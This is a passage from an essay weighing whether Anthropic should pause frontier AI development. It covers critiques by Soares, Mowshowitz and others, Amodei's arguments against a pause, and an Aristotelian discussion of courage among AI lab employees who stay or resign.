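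This is a strong criticism because it accepts the better-us-than-them argument for the sake of discussion. A company that builds only because others would build anyway should want that to change, and should work to change it even if doing so somewhat weakens its own position. Soares thinks Anthropic has not done this. He cites the Anderson Cooper interview, where Amodei came closest to answering the question when he said the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high", though few people would describe Amodei's own estimate that way.

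According to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, issued a statement the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. It accused the company of using its reputation for safety to win the confidence of investors and employees while retreating from its commitments. The center also says that Anthropic tried to weaken bills in California and New York. The statement's supporters included Nobel laureates, but also the co-founders of Hugging Face and xAI, who have commercial reasons to dislike Anthropic. Some supporters favour faster progress, so not all of them wanted Anthropic to stop.

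In the company's defence, Amodei had asked for laws to restrain his own industry and would do so again within two weeks. Hardly anyone does "everything in your power", either. But Soares is right to focus on candour in public. Speaking candidly on television is far easier for a chief executive than pausing, and vague answers give the public less reason to support the laws that would make a joint pause possible.

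### Amodei's case against a pause

In his essay of 30 November, Amodei called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". According to Mowshowitz, he gave three reasons: authoritarian states might get powerful AI first, a pause would delay AI's enormous benefits, and he believes AI can be built safely and promises that Anthropic will stop if that ceases to be true.

Amodei weakens his own first reason. He says the United States has other ways to restrain China, including three bills on chips that he supports, and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei allows, especially if the question is whether China would keep pushing the frontier forward by itself. Saunders makes the same point about rivals who copy. American companies accuse Chinese ones of training their models on the outputs of American models. If the accusation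 is true, slowing down at the frontier would slow both groups.

The benefits of AI are a good reason not to pause forever, but a weaker reason not to pause for a year, since the cures and inventions would still arrive, only later. Some people who might have lived would die because of the delay, and somebody has to weigh those deaths against the reduction in risk. Amodei's willingness to accept shorter delays suggests that he accepts pausing in principle and disagrees about the length.

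Amodei's promise to stop if AI could not be built safely can conflict with the better-us-than-them argument. Suppose Anthropic learned that its next model had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and had good reason to think that a rival's would have a 20% chance. Under the argument it should go ahead, but under the promise it should stop, because a 10% chance isn't safe. Amodei avoids the conflict by believing that the risk can be made very small, in which case both principles allow Anthropic to continue. But people invented the argument for situations in which every option is dangerous and the careful company's is somewhat less so, and in those situations the two principles conflict.

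Anthropic has seemed more willing to stop if its rivals also stop than to stop alone. In a March post on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander wrote that the company had expressed interest in a mutual pause, but that its new safety policy did not explicitly commit to one. In June, Tech Trenches described an early Anthropic pledge to slow down if every rival did so, and dismissed it as one that "never has to be kept", because some rival would always refuse. Mowshowitz presumes that Amodei would object even to a complete pause by every relevant party, and wants him to say so plainly. Without a clear answer, it is hard to tell whether Amodei rejects a pause because others won't join or because he doesn't want one.

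Anthropic waits 14 days before it lets one frontier model help build the next, with exemptions for safety and security work. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier lab to wait 60 to 90 days, so he thinks the right delay is at least four times as long as the one his company will accept without an agreement. That gap fits the replacement claim, but he evidently doesn't believe restraint is pointless unless everyone shares it, because Anthropic waits at all.

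### Who would be brave, and on what beliefs

Pace, who helps to run LessWrong, says Alexander is defending a view that many people he respects find morally wrong. In Pace's view, this shows bravery if Alexander is right, and foolishness and poor judgement if he is wrong. Aristotle would also ask whether Alexander has good grounds for his view, because a person can be right without them. But Pace recognizes that nobody can call these choices brave or foolish without first taking a position on the facts.

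The most important fact is how rivals would respond if one careful company paused. If they would ignore it, a long pause alone gives up influence and protects no one. A leader who ordered one mainly to avoid blame would be a coward in Aristotle's sense, but a leader who ordered it because building was wrong in itself would not. If some rivals would slow down, refusing to pause may be the cowardly choice. A company that thinks a pause might work, but doesn't try one because it is afraid of going first, fears losing its lead more than the danger it warns about. Irving's limited version makes refusing harder to excuse, because the company knows in advance how much it would give up. Anthropic's delay was a step toward such a pause, but its length depends on Anthropic's satisfaction with its own safety work, not on whether anyone follows.

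Continuing to build without a pause is rash if a company relies on a lead it won't have, or on safety methods that can't succeed in the time the lead provides. Alexander and Amodei are more confident than Mowshowitz or Habryka that the lead and the methods will be enough, but neither has offered evidence strong enough to settle the question. Someone who shares their confidence for good reasons, and who has made a serious offer to stop if others do, could build with courage. Someone who thinks building is wrong in itself, as Mowshowitz roughly does, will still not call it courage, just as Foot hesitated to call a bold murderer courageous.

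The crucial belief for employees is narrower. Carlsmith needs his own work to make Claude less dangerous, and needs to be able to notice if it no longer does, but he doesn't need Anthropic to be good for the world. An employee who stops believing their work makes AI less dangerous but stays for the shares is a coward, however dangerous the work. Someone who could have blocked a reckless release but left without trying has also avoided a danger worth facing. Saunders argued for his principles inside the company, won part of what he asked for, and left when he could no longer trust the people who would apply it. That is about as good a case for leaving as an employee could make.

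Courage is easier to recognise in people who leave than in people who stay, because leaving can put their wealth at risk. Kokotajlo, for example, risked most of his. But people who resign from AI labs with a warning can now expect rewards too, such as interviews and the admiration of everyone who already agreed with them, much as people who stay can expect their colleagues' respect. Aristotle thought that citizen soldiers, who also stood firm for the sake of honour, showed something close to courage but not courage itself.
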